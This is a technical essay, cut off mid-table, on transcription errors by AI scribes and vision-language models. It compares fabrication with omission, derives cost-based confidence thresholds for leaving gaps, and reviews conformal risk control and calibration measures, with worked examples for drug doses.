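The physicians were editing a letter rather than comparing a copy with its source. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) collected results from tasks closer to proofreading in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper to their audit. In one study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists looked for missing words in reports where the rest of the text revealed the gap. They found 61.8% on average, with individual scores ranging from 42% to 92%. Even in these easier conditions, reviewers missed about 40% to 50% of the omissions.

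Doctors find errors in the notes AI scribes produce in everyday use. *Ambient AI in primary care* is a survey covering 141 UK general practitioners who were using scribes. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, and about half considered the errors minor or insignificant. Doctors can only report the errors they notice, so the survey does not show how many they miss.

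Fluent errors are probably the hardest to catch because they don't look odd. Fox and colleagues expect this too, but their audit counted the errors scribes made without measuring how many of them clinicians missed. A proper test would give reviewers the same document with fluent errors in one copy and garbled ones in another.

Review may also get worse as systems improve. Fox and colleagues cite a workshop held by the UK medicines regulator, where delegates described clinicians checking less as a product proves reliable. A more accurate system could therefore leave more notes with errors. In a hypothetical example, an AI scribe makes an error in 10% of notes and doctors catch half of them, so 5% of notes keep an error. A new version makes errors in only 6% of notes, but doctors catch just a tenth of them, so 5.4% of notes keep an error.

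### Why fabrication may be the worst outcome

Invented text is harmful partly because it gets through review. Software that checks whether a field contains a valid value will accept an invented dose as readily as a reader does.

People can also act on a fabrication. Once an invented aspirin allergy is in a patient's record, prescribing software can raise an alert each time a doctor orders aspirin, and other hospitals can import the allergy without any record of where it came from. To remove it, someone has to suspect it, trace it to the first note and correct every copy. An invented sentence can also be quoted in a court filing or a news story, where readers have no reason to connect it with a bad scan.

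In historical archives, an extra surname in a list of prisoners from the Uruguayan dictatorship can lead investigators to search for someone who was never there. If the model omits a real name, another document may supply it. But an invented name conflicts with other evidence or seems to add to it, and historians then have to explain a contradiction that the transcription created.

Finally, fabrications damage trust in the text around them. A reader who finds one invented name in a list of fifty will doubt the other forty-nine, because invented names look like real ones. If a name is missing instead, the remaining names are still correct.

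### Why silent omission can be as bad or worse

A reviewer who looks up each statement of the output in the source will find that invented statements aren't there. This check misses omissions, because omitted text leaves no statement in the output to look up. To find omissions, the reviewer has to go through the source and look for each statement in the output.

Automated reviewers also detect added or altered text more reliably than omissions. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues made pairs of medical notes, one intact and one with a single fault, and asked a language model to judge each note against the transcript of the consultation. They measured how often the faulty note scored lower than the intact one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. Across eight setups of the judge, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered text and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. One note omitted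 a patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. The strongest setup passed it in all three runs, although a physician confirmed the omission.

The model detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even then, the better of the two methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it also flagged 6.2% of the intact ones.

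People may not have the same blind spot. In the study by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the outright errors, so they missed most of both. This weakens both the claim that omissions are inherently harder to notice and the claim that fabrications are.

Omissions are also common. Fox and colleagues list three earlier audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. In their own audit the share was 23.1%, largely because their checking procedure rejected omissions more often. It accepted 24.6% of the proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions, since a model can nearly always produce an argument that a summary did not need the missing detail. That argument does not apply to a transcription, which should include everything on the page. But the earlier shares probably overstate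 the problem for transcription, because some of those omissions were reasonable choices about what to include in a summary.

Frequency matters because many small losses can outweigh a few large ones. Omissions may typically be less serious than other errors. The checking models rated 26.5% of the proposed omissions as highly important, compared with 34.1% of all proposed errors. But they rated 52 of the 53 cases in which a scribe left out the diagnosis as highly important.

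The effect of an omission also depends on what remains. In "null demyelination", the loss of a single word left a false diagnosis that reads naturally. Dropping "not", "except", "until" or the decimal point in "2.5" can have the same effect. Such an omission creates a false fact in text as fluent as a fabrication. A long missing passage is often easier to notice because the text breaks off or the subject changes, but a model that skips from the end of one paragraph to the start of another may leave no visible sign of the gap.

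In some records, people take missing text to mean that there was nothing to record. An empty allergy list can suggest that the patient has no allergies, and a contract without an exclusion clause appears to cover everything.

### Which is worse in which document

Invented text is likely to do more harm than missing text where people or programs act on individual entries, such as drug doses, account numbers or names in an archive. It is also likely to do more harm in forms and tables, because their layout exposes omissions. An empty dose box is hard to overlook, and readers can detect a missing row when a column no longer adds up to its printed total.

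Silent omission is likely to do at least as much harm as invented text in running text and in lists of no fixed length, where nothing shows how much there should be. It is especially dangerous where readers take a missing entry to mean "no", and where one word can reverse or limit a statement. It is also the greater risk when the only check is whether statements in the output appear in the source. An organisation that uses a language model to look for unsupported statements will remove many fabrications but leave most omissions.

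A single document can contain both situations. On a hospital discharge letter, an invented dose may be worse than a missing one, because the pharmacist will ask about a missing dose. With allergies, the omission may be worse, since an unnecessary alert is usually less dangerous than a penicillin injection for someone allergic to it. The aspirin case is an exception, because the false allergy could deny a patient urgent treatment. The harm from each kind of error therefore varies from field to field, and so should the confidence a system needs before it gives a reading.

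### The cost of marking gaps

Marking a gap protects the people who depend on the record from a wrong guess, but it creates work for the people who produce the record. Suppose a company transcribes 10,000 forms a day, the system leaves a gap on one form in 20, and each gap takes two minutes to resolve. That is 500 gaps and almost 17 hours of work a day. One person working an eight-hour day can resolve 240 of them. If the company has only one person doing this, the rest will pile up, or she will start to approve them without looking at the page. A vendor whose system guesses can advertise a lower workload, while the wrong guesses harm patients and other people in the records.

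A marked gap can also be lost when a transcription is imported into a database. A field that accepts only numbers cannot store "[illegible]", and if the importing program leaves the field empty, the record no longer shows that the document had a value there. The receiving system needs a separate way to record that a value exists but could not be read.

A gap marker that stays in the transcript helps automated checks as well as people. Fox and colleagues describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2025), who gave language models an original document and an edited copy. The models scored between 86.2% and 99.5% at finding inserted text, depending on the kind of document. For deleted text, scores dropped by an average of 56.9%, but they improved when the researchers put a placeholder where the text had been.

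### Whether highlighting helps

A system can also keep its reading and highlight it as doubtful, which harms the reader less than a gap. Vertanen and Kristensson tested such highlighting for dictated text in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (2008). People corrected a speech recogniser's output with or without red underlining beneath low-confidence words. Overall, the underlining made them neither faster nor more accurate. They found more of the underlined errors but missed more of the others, apparently because they relied on the underlining to show them where to look.

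Whether highlighting helps therefore depends on how many of the errors it covers. Let *b* be the share of errors that readers catch without any highlighting. With highlighting, they catch a share *h* of the highlighted errors and a smaller share *u* of the others. If the system highlights a share *q* of all the errors, readers catch

*q* × *h* + (1 − *q*) × *u*,

which is more than *b* only if

*q* > (*b* − *u*) / (*h* − *u*).

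Suppose readers catch 30% of errors in text without highlighting. When some errors are highlighted, they catch 80% of those and 15% of the rest. Highlighting then helps only if it covers more than about 23% of the errors. If it covers half of them, readers catch 47.5% of all errors. If it covers a tenth, they catch 21.5%, fewer than they would without highlighting.

The calculation treats *h* as fixed, but *h* will fall if the system highlights too much. When 500 words on a page are red and only five are wrong, few people will check them all. A system that highlights fewer words will keep its readers' attention, but is more likely to miss errors.

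VLMs may do badly on this measure because a strong prior can make them confident about a digit that has disappeared. A system that highlights only low-confidence words will leave such a guess unmarked, and the reader will be less likely to check it than if nothing were highlighted.

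## How costs set the confidence a model needs before it transcribes

The rule for when to leave a gap comes from work on machines that read cheques. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, analysed a machine for reading magnetic-ink digits and symbols on business documents. The machine turns each character into an electrical signal, which worn printing and electrical noise distort, so a damaged 4 can look much like a damaged 9. Chow let the machine reject a character instead of naming it.

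Chow's 1957 paper assigned a cost to every outcome, with a misreading costing more than a rejection and a rejection costing more than a correct reading. For each signal, the machine calculates the expected cost of every possible reading and of rejecting, then chooses the option with the lowest expected cost. Chow's 1970 paper covered how errors fall as rejections rise. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprinted both papers. The cost-based model already appears in the 1957 paper, although *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits it to the 1970 one.

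### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a wrong reading costs *W*, a marked gap costs *G* and a correct reading costs nothing. If the system's confidence in a reading is *p*, and that confidence is accurate, transcribing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*. Leaving a gap costs *G* whatever the text says. Transcribing is therefore cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × *W* < *G*, which means *p* > 1 − *G*/*W*.

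Suppose, for illustration, that each gap a model leaves in a prescription form costs $0.50, which pays for two minutes of a clerk's time at $15 an hour. A wrong dose costs $500 on average, and a wrong word in a routine sentence costs $2. The model then needs 99.9% confidence to transcribe the dose (1 − 0.50/500), but only 75% to transcribe the routine word (1 − 0.50/2).

| Confidence | Expected cost of transcribing the dose | Expected cost of transcribing the word | Cost of a gap |
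|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $150 | $0.60 | $0.50 |
| 95% | $25 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| 99% | $5 | $0.02 | $0.50 |
| 99.9% | $0.50 | $0.002 | $0.50 |
| 99.99% | $0.05 | $0.0002 | $0.50 |

A single threshold for the whole page is therefore wrong. Suppose the form has one dose and 40 routine words, and the system is 95% confident in each of them. With a single threshold of 75%, it transcribes everything, at an expected cost of $29, $25 of it from the dose. With a single threshold of 99.9%, it leaves 41 gaps, which cost $20.50. With a threshold of 75% for the words and 99.9% for the dose, it transcribes the words and leaves a gap for the dose, at an expected cost of $4.50.

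The cost of a gap also varies by field. If a pharmacist must phone the prescriber about a missing dose while the patient waits, that gap might cost $5, and the threshold for the dose falls to 99%. If a wrong reading costs no more than a gap, the system should always transcribe.

The cost of an error can also depend on which wrong reading the system gives. In Chow's example, misreading a 4 as an asterisk may be less serious than misreading it as a 9, presumably because an asterisk in an amount of money is obviously wrong. The reading with the lowest expected cost may then not be the most likely one. Suppose a system gives "5 mg" a probability of 0.55 and "2.5 mg" 0.45. If an overdose costs $500 and an underdose $200, the expected cost is $225 for writing "5 mg" and only $110 for writing "2.5 mg". But a transcriber who wrote "2.5 mg" for that reason would be making a medical decision instead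 of copying the page. Leaving a gap avoids the problem, because at $0.50 it costs far less than either reading.

Separate thresholds can also help when the confidences themselves are wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a different threshold for each class. In character recognition, where each letter or digit is a class, a system that is overconfident about 5s but not about 1s would need a higher threshold for 5s.

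### When nobody knows what an error costs

*W* is hard to estimate because a wrong dose may do nothing or may kill someone. Few clinics could say whether the average cost is closer to $50 or $5,000. The table shows what happens to a dose the system reads with 99.5% confidence.

| Cost of a wrong dose | Threshold | Expected cost of transcribing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 99% | $0.25 | Transcribe |
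| $500 | 99.9% | $2.50 | Leave a gap |
| $5,000 | 99.99% | $25 | Leave a gap |

Over this hundredfold range, the decision changes only for doses with confidence between 99% and 99.99%. A clinic can leave gaps for doses below that band and transcribe those above it without settling on an exact figure within the range.

Inside the band, underestimating the cost of an error is usually more expensive than overestimating it. If the true cost is $500, a clinic that assumes $50 will transcribe doses with 99% to 99.9% confidence and lose up to $4.50 on each, compared with leaving a gap. A clinic that assumes $5,000 will leave gaps for doses with 99.9% to 99.99% confidence and lose at most $0.45 on each, compared with transcribing them. A high estimate is therefore better, unless far more doses fall in the upper confidence range than in the lower one.

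The threshold depends only on the ratio of *W* to *G*, which people may find easier to estimate than a price. A pharmacist could say how many phone calls she would make to prevent one wrong dose. If the answer is 1,000, the threshold is 99.9%. The same arithmetic gives the ratio implied by any existing threshold. Atomic Scribe's 95% threshold for typists is right if a wrong word is 20 times as bad as a gap. An organisation that applies 95% to every field assumes the same ratio for doses as for greetings.

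### Reviewers, limited time and flags

If a reviewer catches a share *r* of the wrong readings, and corrections cost little, the expected cost of a wrong reading falls from *W* to (1 − *r*) × *W*. The threshold becomes

*p* > 1 − *G* / [(1 − *r*) × *W*].

A reviewer who catches half of the wrong doses lowers the threshold only from 99.9% to 99.8%. To lower it to 99%, she would have to catch 90%, far more than the physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues caught. If reviewers check less carefully as a system improves, an organisation that measures *r* on a poor system will overestimate it for a better one.

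Reviewers can usually resolve only a limited number of gaps, such as 240 a day for one clerk. Chow's 1957 paper covers this case for errors that all cost the same. For a fixed number of rejections, the system makes the fewest errors by rejecting the characters it is least confident about. When costs differ, it should rank fields by the expected cost of transcribing them. A dose read with 99% confidence has an expected cost of $5, compared with $0.80 for a routine word read with 60% confidence, so the clerk should review the dose first.

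This ranking has the same effect as raising the cost of a gap until the queue can be finished in the day. If the 240th field in the ranking has an expected cost of $5, the system should behave as if a gap cost $5. It then leaves gaps only for doses with less than 99% confidence and transcribes all the routine words, since an error in one costs only $2.

As the confidence threshold rises, each extra gap a model leaves in a transcript prevents fewer errors. Chow's 1970 paper shows that the average number of errors prevented per extra gap is 1 minus the threshold. Around a threshold of 75%, 1,000 more gaps prevent about 250 errors, but around 99.9% they prevent about one and withhold about 999 correct readings.

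Even at a loose setting, some gaps replace correct readings. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, had a small VLM read 3,000 pictures of words, and withheld any reading that changed too much when they slightly shifted or rescaled the picture. They withheld about 315 readings (10.5%), which prevented about 273 errors but also removed about 42 correct readings (13.22% of those withheld). Of the readings they released, 76.69% were exactly right, an average barely above the 75% that each routine word needs in the example.

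A flag is a third option. Suppose it costs *F* for a reader to look at a flagged reading and compare it with the page, and the reader catches a share *h* of the flagged errors. If nobody checks unflagged text, the expected costs are:

- transcribing plainly: (1 − *p*) × *W*
- transcribing with a flag: *F* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *h*) × *W*
- leaving a gap: *G*

With *F* at $0.10 and *h* at 80%, the system should transcribe a dose plainly when its confidence is above 99.975%, flag it between 99.6% and 99.975%, and leave a gap below 99.6%. It should flag the routine word when its confidence is below about 94%, and never leave a gap for it.

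Comparing the three costs also shows that a flag is worth using only if *F* is less than *h* × *G*, whatever an error costs. With these prices, flags are not worth using if readers catch 20% or fewer of the flagged errors, which could happen if the system flags too much.

### How errors add up

A model can read individual fields with high accuracy and still make an error on most forms. If it has an independent 99% chance of reading each of a form's 100 fields correctly, its chance of getting the whole form right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. That chance rises to about 90% at 99.9% accuracy per field, and to about 99% at 99.99%.

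Real errors tend to cluster, because one bad scan causes errors in many fields. With 99% accuracy per field, the extreme case is that all the errors fall on 1% of the forms and the other 99% are perfect. A real collection with that accuracy will usually have between 37% and 99% of its forms entirely right, and we can't tell from the per-field figure where in that range it falls.

If each error does separate damage, the damage adds up and the system can apply the threshold field by field. But sometimes one error ruins a larger unit. A payment fails to reach the right account whether one digit of the account number is wrong or five, so the system has to apply the threshold to the whole number. If digit errors are independent, each digit of a ten-digit account number needs about 99.99% confidence for the whole number to reach 99.9%, and a system that accepted every digit at 99.9% would get about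 one number in 100 wrong.

### Verifying a very high threshold

These calculations assume that the confidences are accurate. If they are, every dose released at a threshold of 99.9% has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so the error rate among released doses must also be at most 0.1%. An organisation can test this by comparing released doses with the pages they came from, but it needs to check a lot of doses.

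An organisation must check about 3,000 doses and find no errors before it can claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent doses would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% only when *n* reaches 2,995. If the organisation finds one error, it needs about 4,700 doses in total, and if it finds two, about 6,300. To show that the error rate for routine words is below 25%, it needs only 11 error-free words.

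Checking 3,000 doses at two minutes each takes 100 hours and costs $1,500, the same as three wrong doses in the example. A hospital may find that reasonable, but it has to repeat the work for every kind of field with such a high threshold. The checkers also have to be right far more than 999 times in 1,000, or their own mistakes will look like the system's errors.

The number of doses needed is higher still when errors cluster. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, Gurram (2026) estimated that errors in receipts and forms clustered so much that a sample of fields gave only as much information as about half that number of independent fields. For similar documents, about 6,000 doses would be needed instead of 3,000.

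A system can also make bad decisions near the threshold even when its average error rate is acceptable. Suppose it releases 900 doses that are each 99.99% likely to be right and 100 that are each 99.2% likely to be right. The overall error rate is 0.089%, which passes the test. But transcribing the 100 less certain doses has an expected cost of $400, while leaving gaps for them would have cost $50. The organisation would have to test the less certain doses separately to detect this.

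### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control sets a threshold from checked examples, without assuming that the confidences are calibrated. For doses, it would work as follows.

1. Choose a limit *α* on the share of all doses that the system may both release and get wrong, for example 0.5%.
2. Collect *n* doses that played no part in building the system, and compare the system's readings with the pages. Suppose *n* is 1,999. This is the calibration set.
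3. For each possible threshold, count the wrong readings with a confidence at or above it. Call this number *k*.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no more than *α*. Here that means (*k* + 1)/2,000 ≤ 0.005, so the threshold may let through at most nine of the wrong readings.
5. Apply this threshold to new documents without changing it.

The next dose has at most a 0.5% chance of being both released and wrong, provided that it and the calibration doses are exchangeable. Exchangeable means that every order of the 2,000 doses was equally likely.

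The reasoning depends on this shuffle, which makes the new dose effectively a random draw from the pile. If someone could check all 2,000 doses, including the new one, and chose a threshold that let through at most ten wrong readings, the new dose would have at most a 10 in 2,000 chance of being one of them. Nobody has checked it yet, so the method counts it as wrong in advance by adding 1 to *k*. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never lets through more errors.

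Very low limits need large calibration sets here too. If *α* is 0.1%, even a threshold that lets through no wrong readings must satisfy 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ 0.001, so the organisation must check at least 999 doses before it can release anything.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poor, but a poor score leads to many gaps. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted fields from invoices and advertising order forms with two VLMs. They used Learn-Then-Test, a related method that runs a statistical test on each possible threshold and accepts it only if the calibration errors are few enough. They allowed an error rate of at most 10% among the fields approved without human review. They could approve only 0.1% to 7.0% of the fields using the VLMs' stated confidences, but 49% to 72% using a score that also drew on image quality, page layout and consistency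 checks.

Jin and colleagues, of the Singaporean bank OCBC, call a single wrongly approved amount or account number a critical financial error. A 10% limit is far too loose by that standard and is 100 times the error rate allowed for the dose in the example.

### What the guarantee leaves out

In its basic form, conformal risk control limits errors as a share of all readings, including the withheld ones. If a system releases half of the doses, an overall limit of 0.5% allows 1% of the released doses to be wrong. Most organisations care more about the error rate among released readings, called the selective risk. One can limit it by replacing *n* with the number of readings above the threshold. The shuffling argument then no longer applies as directly, because a stricter threshold releases fewer readings, which can raise the share of errors among them.

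Gurram tested this version on 13,859 fields that a language model had extracted from the text, not the images, of 800 receipts. Only 49.0% of the fields were correct by automatic grading. With a 10% limit on the error rate, the best procedure released 31.8% of the fields with an average error rate of 9.6%. But when Gurram split the receipts differently between calibration and testing, the error rate exceeded the limit in 47.5% of the splits. A guarantee that holds on average therefore gives little assurance to an organisation that calibrates only once.

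Stronger guarantees, which hold for a given calibration set with high probability, reduced the number of fields released.

| Guarantee at a 10% limit | Fields released | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|
| On average over calibration sets | 31.8% | 9.6% |
| With high probability, if fields are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% |
| With high probability, corrected for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% |
| With high probability, if documents are independent | 6.0% | 2.0% |

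The rows are not strictly comparable, because the first uses a better confidence score and the last limits the average error rate per document. Gurram considers only the last row's assumption realistic, and calls its coverage nearly useless at present.

Gurram also found two avoidable mistakes. The first is building a complex confidence score and setting its threshold on the same fields, which makes the score look better than it is. The 10% limit then failed to hold in 95% of the splits. The second is using a coarse score, because a threshold has to accept or reject all readings with the same confidence together. When one of the score's signals was accidentally missing, large groups of fields had identical confidences, and the share that the method could release with a guarantee fell from 3.0% to 0.1%.

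The automatic grading may have been too harsh, since three people who checked released fields by hand found only 1.3% of them wrong. An organisation that calibrates with overly strict grading will leave fields blank unnecessarily.

### When new documents differ

The guarantee fails when the new documents aren't drawn from the same population as the old ones, which can happen when a clinic buys another scanner, receives forms in a new layout or starts serving different patients. At a clinic that prescribes 50 mg and 60 mg equally often, the model's reading of the smudged dose as "50 mg", which it made with 75% confidence, would be right only one time in four, and no calculation on the old documents could reveal the difference.

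In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) measured such a failure on factual questions. They trained a copy of the language model Qwen3-14B as a selector, which estimates whether the original model's answer is right. They calibrated the selector on 500 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA, then used it unchanged on another collection, NQ-Open.

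| Threshold | Highest acceptable error rate | Error rate on TriviaQA | Error rate on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 35% | 16.2% | 45.7% |
| 85% | 15% | 11.3% | 33.8% |

On TriviaQA, the released answers were well within both limits. On NQ-Open they exceeded both, even though the selector released only 9.5% of the answers on average, compared with 30.9% on TriviaQA. Under a score that penalized errors according to each threshold, never answering would have scored higher on NQ-Open than using the selector. The selector still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well there, so the decline was mostly in calibration.

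Terven and colleagues fitted a simple curve to the selector's scores rather than using conformal risk control, and they did not test it on documents. They also graded answers by exact match, which marked some correct answers as wrong. After they corrected the grades for a sample by hand, the selector's score on NQ-Open was close to that of never answering. But a conformal threshold relies just as much as their curve on new cases resembling the old ones.

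An organisation can look for such a change by comparing its measured error rate with the rate implied by the confidences. If the confidences are accurate, the expected error rate is the average of 1 − *p* over the released readings. Chow suggested a similar comparison in 1970 as a check on a recogniser's assumptions. A sample of 100 released doses from a new clinic is far too small to confirm an error rate of 0.1%, but if the rate has risen to 3%, the sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one error.

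## Reading confidence from a single transcription

An organisation can set a threshold of 99.9% for doses only if its system attaches a confidence to each dose it reads. With a single transcription, that confidence can come from three sources: the probabilities the model gave its tokens; the model's own statement of how sure it is; or a probe, a small classifier trained to judge from the model's internal activations whether a reading is right.

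### Token probabilities

A VLM computes a probability for every token it could write next, so recording the probability of the token it chose takes almost no extra computation. Combining the probabilities of several tokens into one confidence for a dose or a line is harder.

Suppose a line has ten tokens. The model gives nine of them a probability of 1 and the first digit of the dose a probability of 0.5. If these probabilities are accurate, the line is right half the time. Many systems summarise a line by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* probabilities. Here that is the tenth root of 0.5, or about 0.93, which makes the line look more reliable than it is.

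A transcribed line often has one uncertain token followed by near-certain ones, because each token's probability depends on the text so far. If a model gives "50 mg" and "60 mg" equal chances, only the first digit is uncertain. Once the model has written that digit, "0 mg" follows with near certainty.

| Token probabilities | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 at 1, one at 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
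| 8 at 1, two at 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 at 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 99 at 1, one at 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

Both averages obscure a doubtful digit, especially in a longer line. The product of the token probabilities is the model's probability for the whole string, which is what a pharmacist would want to know about a dose. But the product shrinks with length, so it can be very low even for a well-transcribed page. It is also too low when the same text can be written in two acceptable ways, such as "2.5 mg" and "2.5mg", because the probability is split between them.

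The minimum shows which token to check, but it misses doubt that is spread over many tokens, as in the last row. It can also raise false alarms, since the least certain token on a line may be a harmless line break.

Researchers average to compare outputs of different lengths. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes the averaged score as a heuristic. The scores of all possible outputs no longer add up to 1, so a score of 0.93 is not a probability. Averaging still works well for ranking whole outputs. In tests on translation and speech recognition, *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) found that it improved the detection of errors and unfamiliar inputs, with one exception. In that case, the average probably masked the system's failure to copy a single token in long sentences. A single miscopied token matters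 in a dose or an account number, so the product of the token probabilities in that field is a better score.

Even token by token, many errors have high probabilities. *Digitizing Nepal's Written Heritage* (2025) describes a system that reads old Nepali handwriting and flags tokens by comparing the probabilities of the two leading candidates. It flagged 236 of its 941 token errors (25%). In the earlier example of highlighting, readers benefited only if the highlights covered more than about 23% of errors, so these flags would barely have helped. For 127 of the flagged errors, though, the correct token was among the model's top three candidates, so a reviewer could have chosen it from a short list.

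### When the probability comes from the prior

A token probability doesn't show how much of it came from the image and how much from the language prior. In the smudged-dose example, the 9 to 1 prior alone gave "50 mg" a probability of 0.90.

One way to separate the two is to run the model again without the image and compare the probabilities:

image gain = ln P(token | image, text so far) − ln P(token | text so far).

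If the ink has gone completely, a reading of "50" has a gain of zero. If the page supports "60" over "50" by 100 to 1, the probability of "60" rises from 0.10 to 0.92, a gain of 2.2. If it supports "50" just as strongly, the probability of "50" rises from 0.90 to 0.999, a gain of 0.1. A low gain therefore doesn't mean that a reading is wrong, because correct readings of expected words have low gains too.

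Karamolegkou and colleagues used this measure in the comparison described earlier, where the Greek results differed between models. In Arabic, all three models they analysed had a lower median gain for whole-word substitutions than for confusions of similar letters. In Greek, all three sometimes wrote Latin letters instead of Greek ones, and these errors depended strongly on the image, so a check that flags low image gain would miss them.

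*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) takes the 20% of a model's predictions that are least sensitive to the image and identifies those that are wrong but have above-median confidence. These errors are the most dangerous for a system that abstains when token probability is low, because it would release them.

### Calibration measures

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the readings into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share that is correct, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins. With *N* readings in total and *n*ᵦ in bin *b*,

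ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence *c* of each reading and its outcome *y*, which is 1 if the reading is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*cᵢ* − *yᵢ*)².

Lower is better for both, but neither isolates discrimination. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct reading has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table applies all three measures to the hypothetical dose readers from the introduction, each with 1,000 doses.

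| Confidences | Doses read correctly | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every dose | 800 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| 99% for half, 61% for half | 495 + 305 | 0 | 0.124 | 0.80 |
| 49.5% for half, 30.5% for half | 495 + 305 | 0.400 | 0.293 | 0.80 |
| 99.9% for every dose | 950 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.50 |

The first two systems both have a perfect ECE, although only the second system's confidence helps it decide when to abstain. Their Brier scores differ because the Brier score measures both calibration and discrimination.

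The last system has the best Brier score, mainly because it makes few errors. Its ECE would also count as good in most papers, even though it makes 50 times as many errors as its confidence implies. A gap of five percentage points counts the same in ECE at 99.9% confidence as at 60%, so ECE is a poor guide for anyone who needs a threshold of 99.9%. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, which makes figures from different papers hard to compare.

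### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence or underconfidence with one number, the temperature *T*. A model first gives each candidate token a raw score *z*, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by *T* before that step:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*).

A temperature *T* above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. Someone with a set of checked readings chooses the *T* that makes the probabilities best fit those readings, then uses it on new documents.

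The same method works on a finished confidence score, by dividing its log-odds by *T*. With *T* = 2, a confidence of 99% becomes 91% and one of 90% becomes 75%. The order of the readings and any ties between them stay the same, so AUROC doesn't change. The method can reorder readings a little when it is applied to all the candidates for a token, because the result then depends on how many competing candidates each token had, but it still adds no information about the page.

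*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) recalibrated token probabilities with isotonic regression, a more flexible method that maps old confidences to new ones using a step function that never decreases. The tests covered nine text-only reasoning models on maths and general questions. Average ECE fell from 0.197 to 0.069, but AUROC went from 0.655 to 0.647.

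They also found that counting only the tokens of the final answer made calibration worse, with an ECE of 0.296. A reasoning model has usually reached its answer before it writes the final version, which may explain why those tokens are so probable. Similarly, a VLM could compare possible readings of a smudged digit in its reasoning, then give the one it chose a probability near 1 in the transcription.

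### Token probabilities on real invoices

In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) tested confidence scores on 267 fields that OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted from invoices, 73.4% of them correctly. The AUROC was 0.705 for the average token log-probability and 0.692 for the model's stated confidence. A 50% threshold on either score released every field, right or wrong.

Much of the loss came from averaging. Kumar trained a classifier on 14 summaries of the token probabilities, including the minimum, the spread and how evenly the model divided its probability among candidates. Its AUROC was 0.880. Unlike the plain average, the classifier also had the advantage of learning from 1,072 checked fields and using two differently prompted calls to the model.

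A classifier that used only evidence from a separate OCR engine, such as the engine's confidence in the words around each value, reached 0.896. Kumar concludes that document quality predicts errors better than the model's own uncertainty, because a model can confidently transcribe unreadable text. The explanation is plausible, but the test set had only about 71 wrong fields, too few to show that 0.896 is better than 0.880.

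Combining all the signals raised AUROC to 0.928. Isotonic regression then cut the ECE of the combined score from 0.199 to 0.034 and barely changed AUROC, which was 0.926. Kumar, who works for the software company Perfios, also reports 99.1% accuracy when the combined system releases 80% of the fields. That figure can't be right for this test set. Only 73.4% of all the fields were correct, so even with a perfect ranking, at most about 92% of the released fields could be correct.

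### Stated confidence

Asking a model for its confidence requires no access to its internals. A typical prompt includes the model's own answer and a request for a number from 0 to 100. But in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, between 4% and 11% of the replies contained no number, usually because the model answered with a phrase such as "somewhat confident".

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared stated confidence with average token probability on the same answers. Ferdous showed two small VLMs 100 photographs of food and asked them to choose the right name for each from four options, then repeated the test with 18 kinds of damage to the images, such as blur, glare and darkness at different strengths.

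Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, regardless of its accuracy. The other model, SmolVLM, gave a usable confidence number in only one of five pilot attempts. The table shows the results for Qwen2-VL-2B in five of the harder conditions.

| Damage to the image | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
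| Strong glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Medium darkness | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong downscaling | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
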